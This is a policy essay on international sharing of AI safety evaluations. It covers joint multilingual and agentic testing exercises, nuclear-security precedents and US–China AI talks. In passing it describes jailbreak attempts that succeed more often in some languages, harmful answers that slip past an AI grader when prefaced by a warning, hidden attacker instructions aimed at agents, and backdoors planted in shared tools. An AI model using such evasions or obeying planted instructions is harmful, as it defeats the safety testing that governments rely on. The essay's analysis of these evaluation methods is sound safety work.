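NIST acknowledged that two of the benchmarks in the first exercise were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but the teams mainly wanted to learn how to work together.

The second, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), was more revealing. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules worked especially well in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. But English did worse than other languages on privacy, so assuming that English is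 safest would not have predicted all the results.

Reviewers who knew the languages also caught mistakes by a third AI model, which marked every answer. Its verdicts differed from theirs in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu cases. It most often misjudged answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An institute that relied on an AI marker in a language its staff couldn't read would have missed many of these mistakes.

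*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the three exercises. Its findings suggest the objection that a rich country that wants to test models in other languages perhaps needs to hire translators rather than cooperate with foreign governments. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them and marked the results with its own tools. Singapore covered Hindi without any Indian institute taking part.

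But the partners also contributed local knowledge of what to test for, which a translator might not have had. One prompt in the second exercise tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the prompt didn't test misuse under Canadian law. Kenya's tasks mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that is an obvious target for fraud in Kenya but might not occur to a tester in London.

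Adan and colleagues also don't oppose joint work. They want participants to get direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of each exercise. They accept that they can't tell from the documents whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative.

The premise is most convincing for fraud, privacy and ordinary crime, where every country knows something the others don't. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, because most members of the network have no weapons experts to contribute. Language may still matter there, because safety training can weaken when someone writes in another language or mixes several. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the joint testing for this reason in its guidance on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A country without weapons scientists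 could still help check whether a model that refuses a dangerous question in English also refuses it in Korean.

### Comparable results and visible errors

The third exercise tested agents, and the scores were much lower. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates on leaks and fraud of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These figures are hard to interpret because a model could fail by doing something harmful or by being unable to finish a harmless task.

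Canada's work on Farsi shows how a government that sees only the scores could be misled. One model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. When the Canadian team read the records of what the model had done, they found that its tools kept failing in Farsi. They concluded that the model was probably less able to follow an attacker's hidden instructions rather than more careful. The team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

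The hacking part of the exercise tested more directly whether results are comparable. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two open-weight models on the same 119 tasks. They started from common settings and then changed them one at a time. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text the models had to work with barely improved their scores.

The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On the easier of the two sets of tasks, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F was much less sensitive. At a temperature of 1.0, E solved 67.5% of these tasks and F solved 56.5%. Two institutes that used different temperatures could therefore disagree about which model was better at hacking, and they would need a record of the settings to know why.

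The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the models were supposed to use, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. On the easier tasks, a keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may have understated the models' abilities, which is dangerous if a government is using those scores to decide how worried to be.

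Thurnherr, whose paper on the network recommends a good deal of sharing, warns that institutes that all adopt the same methods may all make the same mistake, and that an institute that has promoted a strategy may find it hard to change course. Working together also doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch an error. The summary of the hacking results swaps the two models, so F appears to be the one sensitive to temperature. The French and Canadian sections of the same report give different figures, 60% and 57.1%, for what should be the same English pass rate.

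The institutes partly addressed the first problem by deliberately varying the common test. France used a different model and rewrote the instructions for the AI marker, while Korea tried models of several sizes. This seems the right approach, since a shared starting point makes the results comparable and the variations show how much the results depend on that starting point. Outsiders can spot the slips in the report only because the institutes published so much detail.

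More seriously, the exercises are out of date. Adan and colleagues found none published after the July 2025 exercise. Neither of the later two reports lists the United States as a participant, although the hacking tests used software from CAISI. The lessons about method are probably still useful, but the scores describe models that are well over a year old, and most of the scores came from a single run.

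Britain planned to turn such lessons into guidance. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said Britain would publish best practice on evaluating AI models at the network's next meeting in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall may have meant the network's first guidance document, which was finished in 2026, but it is not clear that anything was published in July.

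### Why the best-informed institutes would share

Britain and the United States know more than the other members, so they have less to gain from simply swapping information. Thurnherr suggests three other reasons for them to share.

Sharing can help countries agree on how to test models. Companies then don't have to satisfy a different set of demands in each country, and they have less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Sharing also lets the countries with the leading companies show that they take the risks to everyone else seriously, which may make other governments readier to cooperate in a crisis. Finally, partners with the right tools and early research results can do work that Britain and the United States would otherwise have to do themselves.

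The joint exercises best support the argument about capacity, since the partners translated thousands of prompts and checked the answers. Kendall gave some evidence for the argument about credibility when she told reporters that other countries had become interested in working with AISI after it evaluated Claude Mythos, but as a minister she is not a neutral judge of her own department's institute. The consensus argument looks weaker than when Thurnherr made it in 2025. It depends on Washington wanting common expectations, but CAISI's duties now include guarding American companies against foreign regulation it considers burdensome.

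Thurnherr did not try to measure these benefits and warned that the framework would need frequent updating. The reasons for sharing also apply mainly to methods and standards. An institute can gain most of the credibility and capacity without sharing dangerous test questions.

### Nuclear locks and what could be passed on

The joint exercises can't show whether useful information can be separated from dangerous information, because they mostly used public questions and simulated tools. Three nuclear regulators' published guidance on AI in power plants is a success, but it contained nothing very dangerous. Past American efforts to make other countries' nuclear weapons safer are a harder case.

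In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with locks, later called permissive action links, that prevent anyone without the right code from using the weapons. Americans would be safer if the Soviet Union had such locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer who fired a weapon could start a war. But explaining in detail how a lock fits into a weapon might reveal how the weapon works.

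In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares how Washington dealt with this problem in four countries. The Soviet case was the simplest. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, gave a public speech describing the locks in general terms, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. The United States kept the designs secret. The Soviet Union developed its own controls, though it is hard to know how much the speech contributed.

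In the 1990s, China asked the United States for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration refused. The idea of such locks was already known, so China wanted the technical details, which officials feared would reveal too much about American warheads. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories did work together on protecting nuclear material, but that work ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese spying.

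After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent roughly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal. It provided training, helicopters, night-vision equipment and radiation detectors, but not the locks it uses on its own weapons. American officials worried about their obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

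Cooperation with Russia after the Cold War went much further. American and Russian scientists spent years improving the fences, sensors and inventories that protect nuclear material. Neither side had to reveal a weapon design, although Russia still kept Americans out of some of its most sensitive sites. Most of the work ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

| Country | What the US shared | What it held back | What limited the transfer |
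|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The general idea of the locks | Designs | Moscow had to develop its own |
| China | Methods for protecting material | Details of the locks | Fear of revealing warhead designs, then spying accusations |
| Pakistan | Training and security equipment | The locks | Treaty obligations and Pakistani suspicion |
| Russia | Years of joint work on protecting material | Weapon designs | Russian secrecy, then the break in relations |

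Ding's explanation is that scientists can convey a simple safety idea in a few sentences, but a complex technology depends on skills that experts have to teach in person. Teaching them takes long contact between scientists who trust each other, which also gives them more chances to reveal something they shouldn't.

Some knowledge about AI testing can be shared with any government, including a rival, such as advice to keep test agents off the open internet and to read the records before trusting a score. But recognising a dangerous answer about weapons, or getting a model to show everything it can do, takes skills that a written guide may not convey. An expert would probably have to teach them by working through real examples with an ally's staff, and those examples are secret.

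The history suggests that governments can usually separate the general idea from the dangerous details, but the details may be what the other country needs most. An ally that receives only the idea might build a poor test and trust it too much.

Partial help can still be worth giving, as the work on Russia's fences and inventories shows. An American laboratory could also run a secret test on the model an ally uses and send back the result, whereas a lock works only inside the other country's weapon. The ally would have to trust the laboratory, however, and suspicions like Pakistan's still exist. The Atlantic Council notes that some of America's partners fear a "kill switch" that would let Washington shut down AI systems they depend on. These countries may prefer a weaker test of their own to a better one they cannot inspect.

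### Middle powers, the Manchester Compact and a fusion centre

In April 2026 Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Most of the technology is American or Chinese, and Kendall noted that five American companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI. No middle power can match that capacity, but together they have more testers, languages and technical experts than any has alone.

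This plan relies mainly on common methods and the premise that no state can find every danger alone. The partners need common methods because they can divide the work only if they can use each other's results. Kendall said the plan should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. Access to unreleased models would still depend on that relationship, as the September request about AISI showed. The middle powers could reduce this dependence by concentrating on open-weight models and models that are already public.

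On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would commit countries to keeping humans in control of AI, and would also cover independent checks on AI, its beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek the compact.

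The part about disclosure assumes that harms cross borders, and it would have to deal with cases like the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox. A general promise of openness would not have prevented that. To be useful, the part about disclosure would need to say who must tell whom and how quickly, and perhaps give each country a contact point that someone checks every day.

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia. This helps with incident warnings, because models from American and Chinese companies are used almost everywhere, but it also means the compact could not safely include dangerous test content. A warning can usually leave out the method of attack, so the compact needs only the easiest kind of separation between what is shared and what is protected. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, since each government would want to know who would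 do the checking and what they would see.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an "AI threat fusion center", where people from different organisations would combine what they know. Hersman describes the dispute over Anthropic's models in June as a "pickup game", in which the government and the company made up the rules as they went along because they had no shared set of facts and no routine for exchanging information.

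Hersman expects the next crisis to be in biology, where sharing information is harder. Cyber-attacks are common, so governments and companies already have ways to warn each other about them. Biological attacks are rare, and there is no established channel for discussing them with AI companies. Much of what the government knows about who might attempt one is also highly classified. The companies know what their models can do but not which threats worry intelligence agencies most. Hersman wants to build the channel before it is needed, and notes that several American research organisations have made similar proposals.

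Like sharing between states, the fusion centre is based on the premise that nobody can find every danger alone, but it applies that premise to a government and its companies. It also depends heavily on separating useful information from secrets, because company engineers would need warnings specific enough to act on, and most of them have no security clearance. Anthropic and the NNSA achieved this separation once, with the list of nuclear risk indicators.

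Hersman's proposal is for the United States and its own companies, so it would not by itself give allies anything. It could even make sharing harder if information that companies now give AISI directly went through a classified American office first. But an ally currently has to approach several agencies and companies to learn about one threat. A centre that also wrote a version of each warning for allies would give Britain or Japan a single place to ask, and the staff who wrote the warning would be best able to judge what to leave out.

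## The argument for withholding

Someone who opposes sharing can accept that AI harms cross borders and that no country will find every danger alone. Their case is that handing over a test creates dangers of its own, which may outweigh the help it gives. It has four premises:

1. A test reveals what a state fears and where it is weak.
2. Recipients leak information or change sides.
3. Knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it more dangerous.
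4. Nobody can undo a disclosure.

Another argument is that a country should secure its own systems before helping others. The White House gave a similar reason for its September request about British testers.

### What a test gives away

Testing whether an AI model could attack a country's power grid requires understanding that grid. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that a rival who joined such a project would learn about the infrastructure too. The choice of tasks is also revealing. If 40 of a test's 100 tasks involve one type of control system, a reader can guess which equipment worries the government most.

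Much of this is not secret, since governments openly discuss their fears about power grids, hospitals and water plants. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that AI's standards and testing practices are partly public because of the technology's commercial origins.

But although the public knows the subjects, it doesn't know how the government ranks them or what score would alarm it. The premise therefore supports protecting test content and some thresholds, but gives little reason to protect general methods. Testers can also reduce the problem by building an invented network, as Britain's AISI does, although a realistic one may still resemble one its designers have seen.

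### Recipients who leak or change sides

The best evidence that secrets shared with allies can leak comes from the project to build the first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as part of a British team and passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Britain was a close wartime ally of the United States, and British officials had vetted Fuchs.

Whole countries can also turn from partners into enemies. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China start its nuclear programme and promised to help with a bomb, but withdrew the help when the two governments fell out. By 1969 their soldiers were fighting on the border. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967, twelve years before the revolution that made the two countries enemies.

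More recent worries concern research partners. The US House Select Committee on China found that researchers with Energy Department funding had worked with Chinese organisations tied to the country's defence industry, in fields including nuclear science and AI. According to AP's *China exploits US-funded research on nuclear technology, a congressional report says*, the committee concluded that these partnerships gave the Chinese military access to sensitive technology. A partner's military ties are a good reason for caution, but they don't show how much any particular project helped a weapons programme.

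Every extra holder of a secret adds to the risk of a leak, and the risk grows with time. If an ally has a 2% chance of leaking a test in any one year, the chance of a leak over 20 years is about 33%. With five such allies, it is about 87%. Withholding does not remove the risk, because a government's own staff can leak too. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also gave secrets to the Soviet Union, so excluding the British would not have kept the bomb secret.

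These figures are only an illustration, and real leaks are not independent of each other. But the figures show why it matters how long a secret stays sensitive, as much as how trustworthy the recipient is. A sender could ask whether it would regret sharing the information if the recipient became hostile in ten years.

### Safety knowledge that also makes models stronger

Some safety techniques improve a model's abilities as well as its behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Elicitation methods used in testing can also make models more capable. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some of their models.

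Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a test of a dangerous ability gives someone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. This seems a bigger concern now that developers train models on tasks that a computer can score. A simulated network that scores every step of an attack could be used for training as easily as for testing.

However, secrecy may not delay a rival for long, because leading Chinese models are only months behind American ones in cyber skills. People everywhere also benefit if Chinese models become safer, because anyone can download many of them. These are good reasons to share a simple technique that other developers would soon find. They are less convincing for a test that took experts five months to build, and nobody can make a rival adopt the safer behaviour along with the extra ability. Withholding makes most sense for unpublished elicitation techniques and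 for automatically marked tests of dangerous skills.

### Disclosures that nobody can take back

A government can't take back a test once it has shared it. If officials are unsure whether to share one, this is a reason to wait, since they can still share it later.

Published information is hard to take back, as the US government learned from the Smyth Report, its official 1945 account of how it had built the atomic bomb. Officials cleared the first edition for release but cut a reference to a problem with running reactors from a later one. Soviet translators compared the editions and noticed the change, so removing the reference only drew their attention to the problem.

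Waiting can do permanent harm too. A warning cannot prevent an attack that has already happened, and 30 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach, time that could not be recovered. The premise therefore supports delay only if the information will be about as useful later. That is often true of a weapons-knowledge test but almost never of an incident report.

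### Securing one's own systems first

The best argument for putting one's own systems first is that reporting a flaw can endanger the country that reports it. If an American agency tells ten governments about a weakness in equipment that American power stations also use, a leak could alert attackers before those stations have installed a fix. The agency also has few experts, and helping allies leaves them less time to protect American systems.

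If officials insist on securing their own country's systems before they share anything, they will never share, because no country ever finishes that work. Countries also use the same software and depend on each other's networks, so an ally that gets a warning may find the next flaw or stop an attack before it spreads.

A fixed head start deals with most of this. Executive Order 14409 already gives the US government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners, and a similar limit could apply to flaw reports, with exceptions for emergencies. The claim would then justify delaying disclosure to an ally, but not refusing it. It applies even less to test methods, which usually don't reveal particular flaws.

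### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask how these dangers apply to technical work that rivals might do together. They consider four risks:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other important technology.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

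They then assess these risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used for training. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software tools. Evaluations include tests and the methods behind them. The table summarises their assessments.

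| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Hidden backdoors that help a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very unlikely for established topics | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | Little direct danger, but states may push standards that favour them |
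| Infrastructure | Possible, though perhaps only slightly | Possible, but partners may notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, through backdoors or misuse of computing power |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible, through elicitation and measures of dangerous skills | Depends on the subject | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

Verification is well suited to cooperation mainly because it confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. Joint development also builds trust, because a state is more likely to trust a checking device that its own engineers helped to design. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues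 suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols are suitable for sharing because they mostly contain what is already common knowledge. Two governments can also adopt the same procedure separately, without giving each other access to their models. Besides incident reporting, the paper suggests common standards for protecting model weights, as long as they don't reveal the weaknesses of an existing system.

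Cooperating on infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A shared computer cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model. The risk is much lower for general testing software, such as AISI's Inspect. Cooperating on evaluations is also riskier because good ones may require elicitation techniques, sensitive knowledge or special access to a model. Bucknall and colleagues still don't tell rivals to avoid either area. For instance, they see little danger in working together to evaluate whether a model produces false or biased content.

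The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement. They did not estimate probabilities, score past projects or weigh the benefits of each area, and they accept that other risks may matter. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese official might well consider foreign inspectors in a data centre more threatening than a shared test. Thurnherr, whose earlier paper sorted information by the risks of sharing it, is one of the authors, so the two papers are not fully independent.

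The specific topic may matter more than the area it belongs to. A rival might have to learn how a chip works in order to check it, while a joint test of how models handle misinformation would reveal very little. The paper's four risks are probably more useful than its ranking, because officials can apply them to a particular project.

### The end of the US–China laboratory exchanges

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories tried this kind of cooperation from 1995 to 1998, when their scientists worked together on subjects such as arms control and the protection of nuclear material. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American weapons secrets and of using the scientific exchanges to collect them. The US government then cancelled the programme, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering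 Suspicions* (2014).

The Cox committee alleged that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including the most modern. China denied any nuclear spying and said that plenty of information about American weapons was publicly available. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, noted that some committee members and outside experts questioned the charges.

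Later that year several of these experts published a detailed critique at Stanford University, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Alastair Iain Johnston, a specialist on China, found problems of fact, evidence and inference in the committee's account of Chinese policy, while the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky examined the alleged thefts. In his chapter, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, Marco Di Capua disputes the suggestion that contacts between the scientists were uncontrolled. He describes elaborate controls in place from the start, and calls the suspension of the exchanges a setback for arms control just as the programme was beginning to produce results.

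The critics were not entirely disinterested. Michael May, who edited the Stanford critique, had once directed Livermore, one of the American laboratories that took part in the exchanges. But the dates support them on one important point, because the best-known evidence of theft, a Chinese document with details of the American W-88 warhead, was from 1988, seven years before the exchanges began.

US intelligence agencies were more cautious than the Cox committee. In April 1999 they judged that spying had probably helped China develop its weapons faster, but could not say how much of its progress came from spying and how much from public sources, contacts with foreign scientists or its own work. Prosecutors later charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 offences, mostly for mishandling secret files, but never charged him with giving secrets to China. Lee pleaded guilty to one of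 the offences in 2000, and the judge apologised for the harsh conditions in which the government had held him.

The episode therefore supports the premise that a rival will look for secrets, but the public evidence does not show that China got them through the exchanges. The episode also shows that suspicion can quickly end a programme, whether or not the programme caused the leak.

Ending contact removed a risk for the United States but also a valuable source of knowledge. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, earlier contacts led to visits by American scientists and intelligence staff to nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. What they learned about the tunnels at China's test site later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. The visits therefore gave China its own grounds for suspicion.

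Some cooperation slowly resumed. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting the laboratory exchanges with less sensitive subjects, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. AI testers could likewise begin with subjects on which cooperation would survive a scandal, such as incident definitions, and keep them separate from any work involving weapons experts.

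### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026. A fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The Washington meeting produced the clearest result, an agreement between the two leaders to establish a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed AI a few days earlier, during trade talks. The Chinese account of the agreement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) closely matches the White House text in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), except that the American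 version uses the term "super intelligence".

If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese system, as one did in Australia, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it was not an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. A shared definition of an incident is the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe for rivals to write together.

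Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would mean sharing practice guidance and perhaps some test methods. After the meeting, he instead announced that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

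Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of the AI dialogue, and the second was due on 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the second round took place. On 24 November, an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argued that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

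Trump has been much less enthusiastic in public. The day after Xi's visit ended, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he said that joint work would mean "giving a lot of secrets" to China (MyJoyOnline, *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*). On 2 October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described him as refusing to cooperate on safety as well.

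Trump's stated reason applies best to developing AI together, which could help China catch up. It applies much less to an incident channel, and his government had just agreed to one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead may even make him more willing to allow talks. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. After Shenzhen, Bessent still described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

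China says it wants more cooperation. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Before that visit, China's foreign ministry had complained that "narratives of threat" were getting in the way of AI governance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi again called for joint work on security risks and for keeping AI under human control.

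These statements commit China to very little. Chinese law bars researchers from reporting an unpublished software flaw to a foreign government, so China withholds information too. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly offered the other its test content or unreleased models, and the experts from both countries who met in Vienna in 2025 to discuss AI in nuclear energy did not propose such an exchange.

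### A project on AI and nuclear weapons

In November 2026 Perry World House launched a project to find measures involving AI that would reduce nuclear risk and that Beijing might accept. The project starts from the poor state of ordinary arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a replacement, and in May the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conference.

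Perry World House proposes using governments' interest in AI safety to restart cooperation on nuclear risk. It thinks governments may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear field than on other AI or nuclear issues. It argues that an agreement made now could still matter for years because armed forces adopt new technology slowly, in reply to the usual objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. Governments could also refer to testing practices in an agreement without revealing a classified programme, because those practices are partly public.

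The last point is useful beyond nuclear forces, since two rivals could agree to follow a published testing standard without exchanging any tests. But their agreement would not show that either side had followed the standard, and checking compliance inside a nuclear command would be extremely difficult. The project has so far set out an approach but no list of agreed measures. It also deals with how armed forces use AI, a different problem from chatbots that might help someone misuse nuclear knowledge.

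There is at least some political interest. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen promising to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its account does not mention AI in connection with that promise.

### What withholding costs

Withholding a test from an ally also carries risk, which people who favour secrecy tend to overlook. The ally will still use AI, and may rely on a worse test of its own. It might clear a dangerous model for use in its ministries because it doesn't know how to bring out the model's full abilities. An attack on those ministries could then expose secrets that other governments had shared with them.

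An ally can also turn to another supplier. In 1998, amid accusations that American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme, Congress put commercial satellites under the strict US arms regulations. A European manufacturer responded by selling satellites without controlled American parts, and customers launched some of these satellites on Chinese rockets. American companies lost market share, although a slump in the telecoms industry also hurt them. The government moved most commercial satellites back to the looser rules in 2014.

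AI offers a similar alternative. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes how Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. Foreign institutes can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it as much as they like, without asking Washington or an American company. That makes China more attractive as a supplier, especially after the 2026 disputes over access.

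The comparison is limited because the satellite rules restricted a product, while most of the AI disputes concern tests and early access. Ministries will usually choose a model for its price and quality, and few would switch suppliers just because the US kept some weapons questions secret. Losing access to a model they already depend on, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June, is a much stronger reason to switch.

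Withholding also isolates a rival less than it seems to. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have co-written more papers with researchers in China than in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues. If a government refuses official contact, its academics will still exchange ideas with the rival's, but its officials will learn less about what the other side is doing.

### Refusing rivals and refusing allies

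Some of the premises are reasons to refuse a rival but say little about an ally. The table separates them.

| Premise | Rivals | Close allies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal fears and weaknesses | A strong reason to withhold test content and thresholds | Weak unless the ally leaks them |
| Recipients leak or change sides | Adds little, since the rival is already the main worry | The main reason for caution, especially with long-lived secrets |
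| Safety knowledge can increase dangerous abilities | Strong for elicitation and automatically marked tests | Weak unless the knowledge leaks or spreads to everyone |
| Nobody can undo a disclosure | Applies | Applies |
| Secure your own systems first | Applies to flaws that a rival could exploit | A reason for a short delay |

A rival might use a list of American weaknesses to plan an attack, but Britain would more likely use it to check its own systems. Learning a better way to test models also gives Britain no military advantage over the United States. If officials withhold information from an ally because of either risk, they must really be worried that it will spread beyond that ally.

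They should then ask how the ally would protect the material. Vetted staff, secure computers and a ban on passing it on could be enough for a cyber test that will be out of date in two years. The same precautions may not be enough for questions about nuclear weapons, even with a friendly government, because the protection would have to last for decades.

A disclosure can't be undone, whoever receives it, but this matters only if the information is harmful. The safest things to share with a rival are therefore guidance, general methods and incident warnings. An ally can also receive detailed results and supervised access to models, and in some cases test content, if the sender accepts the risk of a leak.
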